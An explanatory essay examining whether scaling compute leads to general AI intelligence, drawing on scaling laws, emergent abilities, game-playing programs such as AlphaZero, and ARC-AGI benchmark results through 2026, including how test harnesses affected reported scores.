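The online essay *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* collects reasons to doubt that language models will become generally intelligent by getting larger. It first disputes the argument that models will reach human level at answering questions because they keep getting better at predicting words. That argument assumes that a good enough predictor could answer questions as well as a person does, since any question can be written as a text to continue. But the essay reports that even GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this kind, predicted the next word better than people do and was nowhere near human level at answering questions. A defender of the argument has to say that human-level answers require prediction far better than any human's, and nobody knows how much better.

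The essay then describes a hypothetical program that stores all its training text in a table and looks up the most common continuation. With enough text, its loss would also fall arbitrarily close to the floor. But with Kaplan's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are some 10⁹⁴ possible passages of only twenty tokens, so nobody could ever build a table that worked. The claim that a method will get there eventually can therefore be true even when the method is hopeless in practice.

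Scaling laws answer part of this objection. They give a rate of improvement, and the models in Kaplan's experiments, trained only on web pages, also improved on books and Wikipedia articles. A lookup table would do badly on unfamiliar text. But the laws do not specify what loss a generally intelligent system would have, or whether any particular loss would be enough, so we cannot use the rate to predict when such a system will arrive.

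The essay also draws a comparison with a man who wants to reach the moon by ladder. A ladder's height grows in proportion to the material used, so he concludes that he only needs a bigger budget. Something similar has happened in AI with decision trees, which classify things by a series of simple questions. They can label 45% of the pictures in a standard collection correctly, but according to the essay there is no way to get them to 99%. Such cases show that a method can improve for a while and then stop improving. They are weaker evidence that language models will stop improving, because we know why a ladder can't reach the moon, but nobody has identified a comparable obstacle for language models.

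The essay also doubts that a system trained to predict the wording of research papers could do original research. This now looks too pessimistic about what such systems can become. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. However, today's leading systems get a good deal of further training after learning to predict text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this further training can greatly change a model's performance without any increase in the compute used to train it on prediction. The manuscripts are good evidence that word prediction is a useful foundation for research ability, but they do not show that more training in prediction alone would have been enough.

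### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think that much of this debate mixes up two claims. Their weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss on unseen data falls as a power of the compute spent on training. It would be falsified if developers kept adding compute and the loss stopped falling. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. No experiment can count against it, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak hypothesis uninteresting by itself, since people care about the loss only because they think it is related to ability.

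The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how hard it is to predict what a larger model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) reports that GPT-3 did no better than chance on it after about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was its design or its training objective. Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance after about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without the changes they had suggested.

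In this case the people who trusted in scale were right, but if PaLM had failed, they could have said that the next model would succeed. The claim that some larger model will be able to do a task is like the claim that there is a white raven somewhere, because one example would prove it but no number of failures would refute it. The claim may still be true, and a forecaster can turn it into a testable prediction by naming the task, the score and the amount of compute beforehand.

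Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that even this would not show what the tests measure in AI systems. Psychologists know roughly which abilities humans have and in what order children acquire them, but there is no such theory for AI systems, so a forecaster may correctly predict a score and still be wrong about the ability it reflects.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On their graphs, performance stays near chance over a wide range of compute and then rises sharply. For instance, GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP could do almost no three-digit addition, and models trained with less than roughly 10²² FLOP scored no better than chance on MMLU.

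These thresholds depend on the method used as well as on compute. Models given only a few worked examples began to do four- and five-digit addition at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training models to write out the intermediate steps helped them with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 3,500 times less compute.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in language models' abilities come from how researchers score them. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. If that probability rises steadily from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A test that credits only perfect answers will show almost no progress for a long time, then a leap. When the paper rescored GPT models' arithmetic by counting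 wrong tokens, the improvement was gradual. It also produced apparent jumps in vision tasks by choosing a suitable metric.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to get a long answer completely right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed up by applying two smoother measures to MMLU and a similar test called C-Eval. One was the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the other was the Brier score, the squared error of its probabilities. Both began to improve noticeably only once the loss fell below a certain point, just as accuracy did.

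Chance may also play a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in the random numbers used to set up training. The results fell into two clusters, successes and failures, even on a continuous measure. If bigger models are more likely to succeed, testing one model of each size can suggest a threshold that would not appear in an average over many models of each size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, though only in small models. Together, these findings suggest that scoring explains some of the jumps, including the well-known ones in arithmetic, and that others are probably real.

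The jump can also matter even if the curve is smooth. An accountant has little use for a program that gets nine digits out of ten right, and the program may improve quickly from nearly correct to correct. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the choice of metric should depend on what counts as mastering the task.

The dispute is about predictability. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that bigger models do perform better. If some abilities appear without warning, we cannot use scaling laws to predict a particular ability. But a sceptic then cannot treat the lack of any sign of it in current models as evidence that it is far away.

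### Forecasting ability directly

Researchers have since tried to predict test scores. They usually use compute to predict a measure such as the loss, then use that measure to predict accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that goes directly from training FLOP to accuracy on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems. Such formulas have one important advantage over the strong scaling hypothesis, which is that they predict a specific score on a specific task and can therefore turn out wrong.

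The second step, from loss to task performance, is less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that loss tracks task performance surprisingly well, but the relationship is "far from absolute". *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews research that found models with identical losses can differ substantially on tasks.

The same review describes a way to predict performance without using the loss. Researchers took the scores of about a hundred public models on many benchmarks and looked for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences between the models. A model's values for these quantities helped predict how well it would reason or carry out tasks as an agent. Genewein and colleagues recommend a similar technique, benchmark stitching, as a sounder basis for extrapolation. It combines results from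 different models and tests.

These methods are the best reply to the complaint that scaling laws describe only how well models predict words. They are also relevant to whether good performance shows general ability, since a few quantities could not summarise so many tests unless the scores tended to rise and fall together. But part of that pattern may come from developers training their models for the tests. *Prescriptive Scaling* cites evidence that such training can make performance look more predictable.

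Outside language, *Predict before you train* (2026) tested the whole chain from compute to loss to task performance in models for particle physics. Across 141 versions of the models per task, those with a lower loss in training tended to be better at separating interesting particle collisions from background after some further training. A physicist could therefore estimate in advance how much compute a given level of performance would need. The paper states that its results do not show that loss predicts performance on arbitrary new physics questions.

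Scaling-law forecasts also become less reliable the further they extrapolate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used lower-compute models to predict how often a higher-compute model would solve the problems in a benchmark, then compared the forecast with the actual result. The forecasts were useful when the lower-compute models had at least about a hundredth of the higher-compute model's compute, and unreliable when they had less. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows a hundredfold in a little over three years. A forecast of superintelligence would usually have to reach further than that, and would have to cover tasks for which there are no scores yet to extrapolate from.

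## Chess and Go: from one skill to general ability

Game-playing programs have a much longer record than language models, and the best went from beginner's level to far beyond any human. People often cite them as proof of what computing power can do. They are good evidence that more computing power improves play, but a program can become the best chess player in the world without becoming good at anything else.

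### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

A chess program looks ahead at positions that could arise and estimates how good each one is. Each further move multiplies the lines of play, so looking further ahead takes exponentially more computing power (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov, but it also depended on human knowledge of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how programs of this type evaluate positions using features that grandmasters helped to design, and narrow the search with many chess-specific rules.

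Go has far more possible moves than chess. After one move by each player, a chess board can be in 400 states and a Go board in about 130,000. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might take a hundred years to beat humans at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned partly from records of human games, beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016.

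In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. Goodhill (2017) reported that after three days of training, and with less computing power, it beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0. Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that the program had found advanced strategies that human players had missed for thousands of years.

AlphaZero, its successor, used the same approach for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. A search then plays out promising continuations and produces improved move probabilities, π. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

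(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result and the sum runs over all moves. The first term is small when the network predicts results well. The second falls as its first guesses approach the choices that the search made, so the next search starts from better guesses. The third, with c a constant, discourages very large parameters.

After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. *Learning to Play* (2026), a work on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. However, DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that played chess could not play Go. The training method was general, and anyone who infers that the trained program had general ability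 is equivocating on the word "general".

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He described a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a program based on search or learning overtakes theirs by using much more computation. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, methods that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation. Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if computing power were constant, although much more usually becomes available soon after a project ends.

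Sutton gives a good argument for preferring methods that can use more computing power, but he does not show that computing power is enough, because in each of his examples somebody first had to find such a method. His examples also come from fields where some method eventually succeeded, so they don't show how often no method does. Chess also fits his pattern less closely than he suggests, since Deep Blue combined massive search with a great deal of human knowledge.

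Genewein and colleagues consider a stronger version of the lesson, in which intelligence is essentially search, so more computing power means more search and therefore more intelligence. But their earlier point about brute-force search applies even to chess, and they think breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. AlphaZero supports this view, because it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but its network directed the search to better moves. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1994. Old chess programs also play much better on modern hardware, so both the program and the computing power matter.

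### Is progress "only linear"?

To measure what computing power contributes, Thompson and colleagues compared it with performance in five fields.

| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing power accounts for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating rises by 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating rises by 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
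| Protein folding | Match to the real structure rises by 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration by BP | Drilling success rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

"The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" concludes that linear improvement in chess and Go performance takes exponential growth in computing power. It adds that progress in many fields will become too expensive if chips stop getting cheaper.

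The percentages probably overstate the contribution of computing power. Programs also improved over the same years, and simply comparing computing power with performance cannot separate the two effects. The chess figure of 242 points is still plausible, because Deep Blue's engineers expected about 200 points from a tenfold faster machine. The protein result is based on only five systems. The oil result is also doubtful. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that growth would have raised its success rate by about 228 points. Thompson and colleagues also estimate that without more computing power the rate would have fallen by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the same period. A success rate can only vary between 0 and 100%, so neither trend can have held over the whole period.

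Even if all five results are right, whether progress is linear depends on how one measures it. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player leads by d points, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The odds, which are the stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's, are therefore

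E / (1 − E) = 10^(d/400)

| Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same progress, but as the rating rises by equal steps, the odds grow exponentially and the expected score levels off. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, which multiplies their odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(37.6/400), or about 1.24, each year. At that rate the odds grow tenfold in less than eleven years. Ten times the computing power multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400), or about four.

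So chess programs made "only linear" progress in their ratings, but their odds grew exponentially. Odds are no more natural a measure of intelligence than ratings are, so this does not mean that the programs' intelligence grew exponentially. The odds also depend on how one counts draws. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. It won every game if we ignore the draws, but counting each draw as half a win gives it a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of only 100 Elo points.

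The choice of scale is less arbitrary when the measure has a practical meaning. An offshore well costs about $650 million on average, so each extra percentage point of drilling success saves an oil company about the same amount, whatever its current success rate, and linear growth in the rate produces linear growth in savings. But such measures often have limits. The error in three-day temperature forecasts was 3.0 °F in 2017. If it fell by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing power, nine more such increases would bring it to about zero, and it can't go lower.

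Forecasts about AI in general have the same problem. Genewein and colleagues write that progress would be slow if exponential growth in effective compute brought only linear growth in capabilities, and exponential if capabilities grew in proportion to effective compute. But there is no agreed scale for measuring capability, so the same future could fit either description.

### AlphaGo Zero and human knowledge

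Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from games in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Foom" is his word for an extremely fast rise in AI ability. He had debated it with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson doubted that a better general design would matter much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components built by many companies. Yudkowsky thought one laboratory with a better design could make rapid progress in many fields.

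He saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind got a stronger program by simplifying the design and discarding all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Within about two years, Go programs went from being unable to challenge professionals to being far stronger than any of them. They improved this quickly without redesigning themselves, which had been the main mechanism in his argument for a rapid rise.

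AlphaGo Zero is a good counterexample to the idea that a machine always needs accumulated human knowledge to surpass us. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, and Yudkowsky grants that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo lacks general intelligence. Someone on Hanson's side can answer that simple tools have long outperformed people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that one more such tool does not show that a few of them could do everything. Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that the real world contains many facts that machines cannot learn quickly. He reasonably asks people who believe this to state the assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

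### Why games are special

Nobody can practise running a company or fighting a war on the scale that a program can practise chess or Go. Both games have fixed rules, so a program can work out exactly what position each move leads to, and both players can see the whole board. Practice needs only computing time, and every game ends with a clear result that can be used as a score. AlphaZero's training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or nearly three billion in all.

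The journalist Timothy Lee argues in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, on his site Understanding AI, that chess has misled people because most important tasks depend at least as much on knowledge as on computing power. Much of that knowledge, he writes, comes from slow trial and error, as when Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Lee also argues that if a student reached the limits of what physicists know after twenty textbooks, reading 180 more would not give her a superhuman understanding of physics. He therefore expects AI to level off near the human level on many tasks. He also expects many specialised systems instead of one that excels at everything, because knowing about French literature does not help anyone design a rocket.

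A reader commenting on Lee's essay objects that the physical world follows rules too, and that chess is far too large to search completely. Chess programs succeed by using rules of thumb or learned judgement, as people do. The reader also mentions AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft better than almost all humans even though players cannot see everything their opponents do. So a program can play well without full information. But a program can practise StarCraft without limit, and each game has a clear winner. Knowing the laws of physics also does not let anyone calculate how a battle will end.

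Unlimited practice and a clear score therefore seem to matter more than full information. Some of the achievements that Genewein and colleagues list fit this explanation, including the mathematical manuscripts mentioned earlier, faster methods of multiplying matrices, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A computer can check a formal proof or test a program quickly and cheaply. In such fields, a system can learn from its own attempts and go beyond what people already know. Lee's prediction is more plausible for tasks where each test takes months or puts lives at risk.

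His argument for many specialised systems is less convincing. Knowledge of literature cannot replace knowledge of rockets, but a single system can have both. His stronger point is that much valuable knowledge is in people's heads or in companies' private records, where developers cannot easily get it.

### The first-step fallacy and the continuum

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for a common mistake in optimistic forecasts about AI. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 2012 definition. According to Dreyfus, the fallacy is to assume that researchers have been moving along a continuum towards AI since their first programs, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon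 landing.

Early success is weak evidence that a method will reach its goal, because methods that lead nowhere often start well too. But it is still some evidence. Suppose we think a method has a 20% chance of leading to general intelligence. If it does, it is certain to do well at chess first, and if it does not, it has an 80% chance of doing well at chess anyway. After it succeeds at chess, the probability that it leads to general intelligence is

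0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 24%

Success at chess and Go should change our minds only slightly. As with the ladder to the moon, the monkey comparison makes this success seem worthless only because we already know that the method fails. The Wright brothers' first flight covered less than 40 metres, but it was a real step towards crossing the Atlantic.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applies the charge to more recent AI. The first of her four fallacies is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She gives examples of people describing Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence. Her second fallacy is to assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. Computers mastered chess long before they could cope with a crowded pavement. Chess once looked like a big step towards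 general intelligence partly because it takes people a great deal of thought, while they hardly notice the abilities they use to walk down a street.

The third fallacy Mitchell describes is taking names too literally. Researchers call a test "reading comprehension", and when a program outscores people on it, news outlets report that computers read better than humans. But the program may have exploited statistical patterns in the questions. The fourth is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain, when human thinking may depend on having a body and emotions. Mitchell cites Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power as an example. This objection only partly applies to machines, because even if human intelligence depends on a body, other kinds might not.

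People also mean different things by intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) describes a workshop where the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined intelligence as knowing what to do when you don't know what to do. David Krakauer, who studies complex systems, was more willing to call a system intelligent for its skill in one narrow field. A chess program can qualify under Krakauer's definition but is unlikely to meet Dennett's.

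Genewein and colleagues treat machine intelligence as a continuum. They base it on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages a system's performance over all tasks a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler ones. This contradicts Mitchell less directly than it seems to, because any average gives a continuous scale, whether or not progress at one task leads to progress at others. In a simplified version with a hundred equally weighted tasks, each marked out of 100, a program that goes from 0 to 100 at chess raises its average from 0 to 1. Further work on chess cannot raise the average any higher, and what the program learned may not help with the other 99 tasks.

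### What language models changed

Mitchell's objection applies less clearly to language models. In a comment on a LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much of what the essay said about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard design and a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs, without extra training for each task. AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game, but a single language model can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. Chinchilla, for example, was tested on exams in 57 subjects with one set of parameters.

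As developers scaled up language models, the models often improved at many tasks together, whereas Deep Blue's improvement at chess did not carry over to anything else. The continuum objection is therefore weaker than it was in Deep Blue's time.

The breadth of language models does not prove that narrow skill grows into general ability. These models learn to predict text that covers a huge range of subjects, so their breadth may come from their training data. If so, they learned many skills at once, whereas the continuum claim requires a system to start with one skill and extend it to others. Genewein and colleagues report that present models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning, and that researchers broadly agree that today's methods need additions to reach human-level AGI.

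Reinforcement learning, one of the methods used in research on games, turned out to be useful for more general systems. It improved AlphaZero by strengthening whatever led to good results, and developers now use it on language models too. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning, have begun to take as much computing power as learning to predict text, or more. By contrast, Deep Blue's handcrafted knowledge of chess was of little use outside chess. In 1997 it would have been hard to tell which ideas from game-playing would matter later. It is also hard to tell how much of a language model's broad ability would carry over to problems unlike anything in its training, which the ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure.

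## ARC-AGI: a test meant to separate skill from general intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in a 2017 essay against the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected to judging a system's intelligence by its skill at a known task. Skill depends on how much the system already knows and how much it has practised, so a developer with unlimited training data can raise that skill as far as the budget allows. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

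### Skill and efficient learning

Without its weighting terms, Chollet's formula takes a chosen level of skill and averages this ratio over many tasks:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge built into the system before it starts, and experience is what it then learns from. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that experience.

A chess grandmaster who had played 20,000 games of 80 positions each would have seen 1.6 million positions. AlphaZero trained on nearly three billion, about 1,800 times as many. AlphaZero was the better player, but on Chollet's view the grandmaster may well be more intelligent. Compute increased AlphaZero's skill by producing more games for it to learn from.

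However, the formula does not count how much a system calculates. A system that mastered a new game in ten moves would do very well by this measure even if it calculated for a year between moves. The definition also allows that more compute could increase intelligence. If larger models learned new tasks from fewer examples, they would be more intelligent by Chollet's standard, and only experiments can establish whether they do.

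### Three versions of the test

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that each task in the first version typically has two to six pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. For example, if the first grid has scattered blocks and the second has the same blocks in a heap at the bottom, the rule is that blocks fall. The next task has a different rule. Chollet tried to make the tasks require only concepts that small children understand, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

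The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released version 2 in March 2025. It has the same format but harder rules, some of which interact. Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a set of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal.

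Version 3 rewards players for needing few actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a news report on the launch, gives the score for each level as

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the human took 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 earns 25% and one that takes 100 earns 1%. A total of 62.7% could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human, or from matching the human on some levels and failing others.

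The human standard at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, describes the standard as the median among players who finished the level, which is easier to match. Although people have solved every game, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

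### Scores from 2020 to December 2026

ARC Prize tests companies' models on a semi-private set of tasks, which it does not publish. It tests contest entries on a separate private set, without internet access. Developers often report their own scores on the public tasks.

Early language models did badly on version 1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, scored about 5%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best private-set score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, with two compute budgets.

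| Version | Date | System | Score | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | About $20 a task |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 with 172 times the compute | 87.5% | – |
| 1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | – |
| 2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – |
| 2 | Late 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% | $0.20 a task |
| 2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | – |
| 2 | December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% | – |
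| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| 3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | About $10,000 in total |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| 3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize verified these results on the semi-private set or, for contest entries, on the private one. The $20 for o3 was an early estimate, and later estimates were higher. The 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6 is a revised figure; The Decoder reported 0.25% at launch. The December 2026 results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms the contest score.

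### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on version 3. The same model ran in a different harness, the software that connects a model to a task. In a game, the harness gives the model the current grid, carries out the model's action and determines how much of the earlier play remains in the model's input.

In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each move from a list of recent moves and some brief notes. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to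 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. In its Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the developer designed for the model, which in Astra's case means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six settings for how much it reasons:

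| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning helped a great deal in the Standard harness, at least from the low setting upwards, but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model probably used much of the extra reasoning to recover what it had already worked out. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, so better use of memory helped more than extra spending.

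TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. However, the harness does not explain all of Astra's success in the Provider Adapter, because Sol scored only 38.3% with similar memory features on the public games, which were easier for it than the hidden ones.

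According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built for the test. This distinction seems sensible. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so erasing a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that human testers did not have. But the designers of a custom harness may have done part of the thinking for the model. With one hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

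Zeng and colleagues report a score of about 99% on the public games with a harness in which Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test it and use it to plan. They also had a stronger model retry any game with a score below 80 and kept the better score. ARC Prize has not verified the result.

### What more compute contributed

Larger training runs alone did little to raise scores on version 1. Training GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as training GPT-3, but GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, solved only about 5% of the tasks. GPT-4o was far better than GPT-3 at writing and programming, which fits Chollet's claim that more compute can improve a model's skills without much improving its ability to learn something new.

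The two o3 results give a rough measure of how much extra test-time compute helps. Using 172 times as much raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. The gain looks larger when measured by the failure rate, which fell by nearly half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The smaller compute budget cost $20 a task, so at the same rate the larger one would have cost about $3,400. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models think for longer.

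Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. It trained o3 to reason in steps and correct itself, which made extra thinking time useful. But reinforcement learning uses compute too, and companies rarely publish how much compute they use for each stage of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

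Preparing a system for the test can be surprisingly cheap. Cognizant trained a model with 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC data, and it solved about 76% of version 1's public evaluation tasks. That is close to o3's score with the smaller budget, although o3 faced hidden tasks. Training and testing took a little over four hours on a single H100 chip, which can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. The total was therefore at most about

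10¹⁵ × 15,000 = 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

or less than a millionth of the estimate for training GPT-4. The small model can only do ARC puzzles, and it solved just 17% of version 2. OpenAI had also trained the o3 that ARC Prize tested on many of version 1's public practice tasks. A high score on version 1 is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence, even though Chollet designed the test to resist preparation.

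The fall in cost also suggests that methods mattered a great deal. ARC Prize limits contestants to $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The 2026 winner did better on version 2 than o3 had done on version 1, and if it kept to that limit, it did so for about a fiftieth of the cost per task. At the long-run rate of 1.5 times a year, cheaper hardware would account for a factor of only 2.25 over those two years. The rest came from better models and methods, though the cost per task leaves out the cost of training the open models that contestants build on.

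People are still much cheaper than Astra on version 3. Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private set at a cost of at least $171 a game, assuming the set has 110 games, the most it can have because 25 of the 135 games are public. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### General ability or targeted effort?

These results can be read as evidence that scaled-up systems have acquired general ability. Astra had no instructions for the hidden games, yet in the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This efficiency is better evidence than the score, because Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns how much experience a system needs. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

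Earlier models had failed in ways that look like weak reasoning. *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, in The Decoder, describes an ARC Prize study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which the models mistook new games for Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. Astra, by contrast, wrote compact notes on the objects, the rules and its plan, in a notation it had made up for the game.

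The contests also give this reading some support. Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 contest on version 3, had earlier told ARC Prize that its gains came from better base models and their ability to handle images. Hand-built tools had made its results worse.

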